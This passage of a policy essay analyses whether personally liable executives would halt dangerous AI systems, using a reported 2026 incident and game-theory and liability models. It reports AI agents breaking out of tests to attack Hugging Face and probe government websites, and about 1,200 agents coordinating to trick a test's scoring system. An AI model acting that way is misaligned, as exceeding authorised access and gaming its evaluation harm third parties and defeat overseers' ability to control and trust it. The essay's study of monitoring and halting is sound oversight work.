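OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alerts, but has not made anyone personally liable. Monitoring software examines the models' reasoning and actions, and should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

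This rule addresses deferral because staff no longer need proof of danger before they stop. On 27 June, the on-call staff had traced the alert to real agent activity, so they could not have dismissed it as a false alarm. Under the new rule, they should have paused the test if the alert had counted as serious enough to page them.

The pause still depends on people. CyberScoop reports that unresolved problems will automatically pause the work, but OpenAI's report says only that staff are expected to pause it. The company is working on a system to end a test if paged staff do not respond. Until that exists, a test can run past the 30 minutes if an engineer does not act.

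OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is believable, but the company tuned the monitoring after studying this incident, so it may work less well on an unfamiliar one. More alerts might not have been enough, since staff received one in June and let the run continue.

The report also promises to "clarify decision rights" for incidents in which models misbehave, including who can pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Under a law requiring a named accountable executive, the company would have had to do something similar in advance. But it could give these powers to the people on call, who can act within minutes, and make an executive answerable for whether the arrangement works. For an incident that starts on a Saturday, that seems better than asking the executive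 to make every decision.

### Halts without a liable executive

Companies did stop some of their most valuable work in 2026 without the threat of personal penalties:

- OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August, according to another Axios article, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
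- Anthropic suspended external cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.
- OpenAI stopped the affected training run after the incident of 20 September. It then said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The Associated Press linked this wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.
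- OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal.

These decisions are evidence against the idea that executives will halt AI systems only if they are personally liable. OpenAI and Anthropic probably lost a good deal of research time to the pauses, and their competitors could use that time to catch up.

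The pauses in training and testing came after agents had already got out. By August, executives had strong reasons to stop because the Hugging Face attack was public, investigators were asking questions, and a second attack so soon would have been very hard to explain. In late June, only a few employees knew about the problem and none of those pressures existed. Liability would be most useful in that earlier period, when a company can still avoid harm and nobody outside it knows enough to complain.

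The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was different because OpenAI acted on internal test results before the public had access to the model. It is the best example from 2026 of a company halting early without a liable executive. But halting was easier in this case, since the model had no public users and would stay unreleased unless someone acted.

Anthropic's suspension of tests makes an accident during testing less likely, but stopping external testers' work for several weeks also leaves the company knowing less about its models, because those testers can find dangers it has missed. Holding executives liable only for accidents could therefore lead them to test too little.

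### Finding out who decided

OpenAI's report does not identify who ordered the July shutdowns. It attributes the decisions to "OpenAI" and describes a response by teams across the company, which reported regularly to executive leadership. Readers therefore cannot tell from the report whether one executive gave the order or a group agreed on it, or whether anyone argued for stopping sooner.

The independent investigation did not settle this either. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned over six days at OpenAI's premises. They worked for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Greenblatt was on contract from Redwood Research, another research organisation. Greenblatt (2026) reports in his summary that about 1,200 agents used the message board and spent days on joint efforts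 to trick the test's scoring system.

They studied the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the 27 June decision to let the run continue, and the alert and shutdown of 19 and 20 July. It included the 7 July restart, but a study of agents was unlikely to establish which manager had approved the restart.

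Public hearings have the same problem if a company can choose who attends. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear in Sydney and sent Kwon instead. Kwon was senior enough to apologise for the company, but his title does not show whether he took part in the decisions he apologised for. Under a regime like the SMCR, a Statement of Responsibilities would have identified the person to call.

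The Australian government has set up a task force on the breaches. In the United States, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August while investigating the Hugging Face attack, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. Messages from 27 June and 7 July could show who knew about the agents' behaviour, who could have stopped the tests, and whether each person was waiting for someone else to do it.

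## When would a personally liable executive halt an AI system rather than wait?

A personally liable executive would halt an AI system when the punishment they expect for letting it run outweighs what they would lose by halting it. Naming one person stops that person from waiting for colleagues, but it makes no difference if halting would still leave them worse off. Two simple models, one of a group and one of a single executive, help separate these two reasons for waiting and show how severe a penalty would need to be to prompt a halt. The sums of money in the examples are illustrative, and real executives would not calculate so precisely.

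### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled waiting for others to act as a game. Everyone in a group benefits if one member acts, but only those who act bear the burden. He connected the game to the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané had found among bystanders.

Suppose *n* people could each halt a dangerous system. If at least one of them does, everyone gains *b*. Anyone who halts it also loses *c*, which is less than *b*. They all choose at the same moment, without knowing what the others will do.

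Someone who halts ends up with *b* − *c*. Someone who waits gets *b* if anyone else halts, and nothing if nobody does. If each person waits with probability *q*, all the others wait with probability *q*^(*n* − 1). Were halting the better choice, everyone would halt, and each would then prefer to leave it to the rest. Were waiting better, nobody would halt, and each would then prefer to act. When everyone behaves alike, the game therefore settles where the two choices are worth the same:

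*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n* − 1))

Solving this gives the chance that each person waits:

*q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1))

The chance that all *n* of them wait is (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)). The results below assume that whoever halts the system loses a quarter of what each person gains from the halt (*c*/*b* = 0.25).

| People who could halt | Chance that each waits | Chance that nobody halts |
|---|---|---|
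| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 4 | 63% | 16% |
| 10 | 86% | 21% |

In still larger groups, the last figure levels off at 25%, the ratio of cost to benefit. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) applies the same formula to people evacuating a room where someone is injured.

Experiments support only part of this. In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but that groups with no volunteer became rarer. They could explain this by allowing for some randomness in people's choices, since a large group is more likely to include someone who acts unexpectedly. Ginzburg (2025) reports in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* that other experiments have generally had the same result. The table therefore probably overstates the risk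 that a large group never acts.

The group may still act late. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) analysed a version in which people can see whether anyone has acted and decide how long to hold out while their losses from delay mount. In a simple case with *n* identical people, where halting the system costs whoever does it *c* and each person loses *d* for every day it runs, the average wait before anyone halts it is (*n* − 1)*c*/(*nd*) days. If halting costs £400,000 and each day of delay costs each person £100,000, one person alone halts at once, two people take two days on average, and four people take three.

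### What naming someone changes

The game has other solutions, in which one particular person acts and everyone else waits. Diekmann (1993) notes that people usually cannot reach one of these without coordination. A law that names an accountable executive could provide that coordination, because everyone would know who should halt the system, and the executive would know that nobody else would.

This works only if halting is already worth it to that executive. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, ran an experiment that shows how many people might not meet that condition. They gave a $10 bonus to every member of a group except one. Those with a bonus had 30 seconds to volunteer to give up part of it to help the member without one, and they did not find out whether anyone else had volunteered.

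When only one person could help, about a fifth declined to give up $1 to do so, and about two fifths declined to give up $4. Singling these people out would not have changed what they did. Bergstrom and colleagues estimated that another 15% to 38% were "last-resort types", who would help if nobody else did but preferred to leave it to someone else. Naming one of these people as responsible could get them to act instead of wait. The percentages are weak evidence about executives, because the stakes were tiny and the helpers gained nothing for themselves, but both groups probably exist in companies.

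### The executive's calculation

For a named executive, much of the benefit of halting is a punishment avoided. Five quantities matter:

- *p*, the chance that the system will cause serious harm if it keeps running;
- *s*, the chance that a regulator or court will punish the executive if it does;
- *L*, what that punishment would cost the executive;
- *K*, what halting costs the executive in any case, such as a lost bonus; and
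- *R*, the extra penalty for a needless halt, such as damage to their career.

Waiting has an expected cost of *psL*. Halting costs *K*, plus *R* if the system would have done no harm, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. The executive therefore halts when *psL* is greater than *K* + (1 − *p*)*R*. Rearranged, this means halting when

*p* > (*K* + *R*)/(*sL* + *R*)

If *sL* is less than *K*, the right-hand side is greater than 1, so the executive would leave the system running even if they were certain it would cause harm.

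Suppose a halt would cost the executive a £200,000 bonus, and a needless halt would also do £100,000 of damage to their career. The table compares three penalties. Its last column assumes that the company protects anyone who halts a system in good faith, which reduces *K* to £20,000 and *R* to zero.

| Penalty | *s* | *L* | *sL* | Halts if the chance of harm exceeds | The same, with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
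| Small fine | 50% | £80,000 | £40,000 | Never halts | 50% |
| Career ban, rarely enforced | 5% | £5 million | £250,000 | 86% | 8% |
| Career ban, reliably enforced | 80% | £5 million | £4 million | 7% | 0.5% |

The small fine, about the size of the one the PRA imposed on TSB's former chief information officer, fails here because the executive would rather pay it than lose the bonus. A rarely enforced ban does little better, because the executive would halt the system only when at least 86% sure of harm, and few executives would ever be that sure while there was still time to prevent it. Protecting the executive lowers that threshold to 8%, almost as much as enforcing the ban 16 times as often would, and requires no extra investigations.

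The model leaves out conscience. OpenAI and Anthropic halted work in 2026 without any threat of personal penalties, so executives weigh other things too, and one who cares about the victims will halt sooner than the model predicts. The model also gives a penalty years away the same weight as one due today. UK investigations can last five years, while an executive who halts loses the bonus at once, which makes waiting more attractive.

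### Too much halting

A heavy penalty can make an executive halt systems that ought to keep running. Suppose a halt would cost customers and the company £10 million in lost service, and the possible harm is £50 million. Halting is worthwhile for society only if the chance of harm is above 20%, but an unprotected executive who faces a reliably enforced ban would halt once it reached 7%. At a 10% chance of harm, the executive would halt the system at a cost of £10 million to avoid an expected loss of £5 million.

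If the possible harm were £1 billion, society's threshold would be 1%, and the same executive would wait too long. So the same penalty can be too severe for a model that recommends loans and too weak for one that can attack computer networks. In the £50 million case, regulators could bring the executive's threshold to 20% by enforcing the ban about 28% of the time, but no regulator can control its enforcement that precisely. Deciding in advance which events require a halt would be easier.

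### Waiting one more day

An executive can usually order another test and decide tomorrow whether to halt the system. Suppose that test has a 25% chance of showing that the system is safe. Waiting for it would then save the unprotected executive an expected £75,000, which is 25% of the £300,000 cost of a needless halt. If the chance of harm during that day is 1% and the ban is reliably enforced, waiting has an expected cost of £40,000, so the executive waits.

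When the possible harm is £1 billion, waiting is bad for everyone else, because one more day creates an expected loss of £10 million to save an expected £2.5 million. If the test is inconclusive, the executive can repeat the same reasoning the next day. At 1% a day, the chance that the harm happens within 30 days is 26%.

A larger penalty would shorten the wait, but a deadline limits it more directly. OpenAI, for example, allows 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, after which an inconclusive test no longer justifies running another.

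### Who really pays the fine

Critics object that insurers or employers could pay the penalty. If one of them covered 90% of a £5 million penalty, *L* would fall to £500,000. Even with reliable enforcement, the unprotected executive would then halt only once the chance of harm exceeded 60%.

UK rules partly address this. The FCA handbook chapter *GEN 6 Insurance against financial difficulties* bars firms other than sole traders from paying a fine that the FCA imposes on a present or former employee, director or partner. Firms also may not arrange or claim on insurance that covers such a fine. They may insure the cost of defending an FCA case, which helps executives contest it but doesn't reduce the fine if they lose.

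This chapter covers only the FCA's own fines and the firms it regulates, so a law for AI developers would need a similar rule. An employer could still get round such a rule by raising the executive's salary afterwards. A ban on the executive is harder to offset, because the company would have to replace years of income and could not restore the executive's career.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that the effect of the company's own insurance on safety depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer that can check whether a power company has installed a safety device can charge less when it has, which gives the company a reason to install one. But the insurer may be unable to tell how well the company trains the operators of its nuclear plant, and the company then has less reason to train them. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability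 insurance*, reaches a similar conclusion about compulsory insurance.

An AI developer's insurer could test the shutdown mechanism and time a shutdown drill. Judging whether an executive takes warnings seriously would be much harder, so insurance cannot replace the executive's personal liability.

### Harm beyond anyone's means

A large AI failure could cost far more than any executive owns. Shavell calls people who cannot pay for the harm they cause "judgment proof". Raising their liability above what they own has no effect on them. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because $30,000 is all they can lose.

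Shavell also found that the problem is less serious under a negligence rule, where people who take proper care owe nothing, than under strict liability. Suppose an executive with £5 million could restrict a model for a week, at a personal cost of £200,000, and so reduce the chance of a £1 billion disaster from 6% to 3%. Under strict liability, if any disaster would cost them everything they have, the restriction is worth only £150,000 to them (3% of £5 million), so they don't order it. Under a negligence rule that treats the restriction as proper care, ordering it removes their entire 6% risk of ruin, which is worth £300,000 to them, so they order it.

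This favours a reasonable-steps test like the UK's over liability without fault, at least for individuals. That test does not fully solve the problem, since an executive with only £1 million would still not order the restriction. Bans and prison sentences can punish people who have no money, but these penalties are also limited, because nobody can lose more than the rest of their career or their freedom.

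### Catastrophes that nobody survives to punish

In the worst cases, the chance of punishment could fall as the harm grows. A court cannot try an executive who died in the disaster, and a government in chaos may not try anyone. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* separates defendants who never come to court from those who come but cannot pay. A higher penalty can make up for infrequent trials if the defendant can pay it, but not for a complete absence of trials. If *s* is zero, no executive would halt a system out of fear of punishment, however likely the harm.

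An executive who would die in the catastrophe already has a much stronger reason to prevent it than any law could provide. But their colleagues have the same reason, so each may still wait for someone else to act, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Fear of death also will not motivate an executive who underestimates the danger.

The solution is to punish executives for failing to halt a system even if no harm follows. Suppose a law requires the executive to halt a model that escapes its test environment, inspectors discover 40% of violations, and the fine is £1 million. Ignoring the rule then has an expected cost of £400,000, more than the £200,000 bonus. The executive faces no penalty for a needless halt, because the rule required it. The size of the possible catastrophe and the state of the courts afterwards don't affect the calculation, since the regulator can act while the company and the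 courts still exist.

### Blame without control

A named person can also become a scapegoat. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people who work with automated systems to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. When such a system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over the system, and the system keeps its reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A pipe had been clogging for weeks, but the plant's managers chose not to shut down the reactor. When workers tried to clear the pipe one night, they accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. Automatic safety systems took over, but a relief valve stuck open and let water escape. The control room did not show the water level clearly, so the operators thought there was too much water and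 switched off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and the managers, who could have calmly shut down the reactor weeks earlier, received much less attention.

A law aimed at senior executives should shift blame towards managers who have the power to halt a system. It would fail if a company could give someone a senior title but require the chief executive's permission to stop anything. Before punishing a named executive, a regulator should therefore have to show that the executive had the power to order the halt and access to the relevant warnings. If the executive lacked either, the regulator should pursue whoever withheld it. The company should stay liable too, so that it cannot escape punishment by blaming one employee.

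### Paperwork and empty posts

Some UK senior managers responded to personal liability by producing documents to protect themselves, and an AI executive might do the same. If a long memo reduced the chance of punishment under the career ban from 80% to 20%, the executive's threshold for halting would rise from 7% to 27%. The executive would then wait at levels of risk to other people that would have prompted a halt without the memo.

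Records are still useful, because a regulator may be unable to prove anything without them, but it matters when the executive has to write them. A law could let the executive halt a system first and give reasons within two days, but require written reasons before the system can keep running or restart. If a trigger requires a halt, written reasons should not excuse an executive who ignores it.

Good candidates may refuse a post that carries personal liability. If an executive has a 2% chance each year of a penalty worth £5 million, the expected cost is £100,000 a year, which a large AI company could easily add to the salary. UK banks mostly filled their senior posts without paying extra for the risk. A bigger worry is that higher pay might attract people who underestimate the risk and would also be slow to halt a system.

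Some people prefer to be the one who acts. In the experiment by Bergstrom and colleagues, between 15% and 36% of participants volunteered at the first possible moment, even though others could have. A company could look for executives who have behaved similarly, such as by stopping a project to their own disadvantage, although someone who enjoys stopping things could halt the system too often.

### One executive at each of several companies

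Naming one accountable executive at every company leaves the executives at different companies waiting for each other to act. Suppose an AI agent is breaking into computers, and any of four companies could stop it: the developer, the cloud host, the business using the agent and the network provider that connects it. A law has named one executive at each.

All four face the reliably enforced career ban, and the chance of serious harm is 20%. If nobody halts the agent, each has an expected penalty of £800,000. Halting it would cost the executive who acts £200,000, with no extra penalty if the halt proved needless. Any of them would halt the agent if the others could not. But if another company acts first, an executive avoids both the penalty and the cost of halting. The ratio of cost to benefit is again 0.25, so the chance that nobody halts is 16%. Doubling the penalty reduces this to about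 6%.

Real companies can telephone each other, which should help. Diekmann thought the game had a definite answer only when the players could communicate freely. But a call can also delay a halt if the host asks the developer to investigate and then does nothing until it hears back.

A law could instead set the order in which the companies must act. The developer might have an hour to stop the agent. If the developer had not confirmed by then that the agent had stopped, the host would have to disconnect it, with its own deadline and liability. This recreates the solution in which one known person acts and another takes over if the first fails.

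Sometimes several companies have to act together to halt the agent, for example because copies of it are running on two cloud hosts. In a preliminary draft, Friehe and Tabbach (2015), in *Solving the generalized volunteers' dilemma*, compare penalties for failing to act with penalties that depend on the outcome. If the harm continues until both hosts act, neither gains by acting alone, so under outcome-based penalties both may do nothing because each expects the other to do nothing. Penalizing each host for failing to disconnect its own copy removes this problem, because its penalty no longer depends on what the other host does. But the regulator then needs more information, as Friehe and Tabbach acknowledge. It has to determine when acting is worthwhile and who acted, whereas for an outcome-based penalty it only has to know how much harm occurred.

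### What the post would need

These calculations support a duty to halt a system when it meets triggers that the company has written down in advance, so that an executive can breach the duty before anyone suffers harm. One trigger might require a halt within an hour if a model reaches an outside computer without permission. A regulator should approve the triggers, since a company that chose its own could set them so high that they never applied. A missed safety test should also count as a trigger, or the executive could avoid halting a model by not testing it. Inspectors would have to check the company's logs at random, because outsiders are unlikely to report a breach that caused no harm.

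Triggers will not cover every danger, so the executive also needs the authority to halt a system on their own judgement, without the consent of the chief executive or the board. The board could later allow a restart, giving its reasons in writing. There must also be a deputy for when the executive is unavailable. But when both are available, they face the two-person volunteer's dilemma, which in the earlier example left a 6% chance that nobody halted the system. A rota should specify which of them is responsible at any hour.

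Protection for halts made in good faith should cover the executive's job and bonus. Leshem and Tabbach (2016) go further in *Solving the Volunteer's Dilemma*, arguing that when any one of several people could prevent a harm, rewarding those who help is nearly always better for society than punishing those who don't. A large reward for halting an AI system would encourage false alarms, but a guaranteed bonus only removes a loss. A halt could still cost the executive more in lost share value than the bonus is worth, so the executive should own few company shares or none. Protection should not cover halts made in bad faith, such as halting a rival's project to win an internal argument.

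Experiments on failing projects suggest that an executive who approved a launch will find it harder to reverse than someone who didn't. The executive who can halt a system should therefore have had no part in deciding to release it. Another useful safeguard is a rule that keeps a model off the market until a named person has signed for its safety, but the two conflict if the same executive holds both powers.

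Two executives could divide the work by time, with one signing for the release and the other taking over the power to halt when the model went live. Only one would have authority at each stage, so neither could leave a decision to the other. The second executive would know less about the model, so the company would have to hand over the test results and any staff objections along with the authority.
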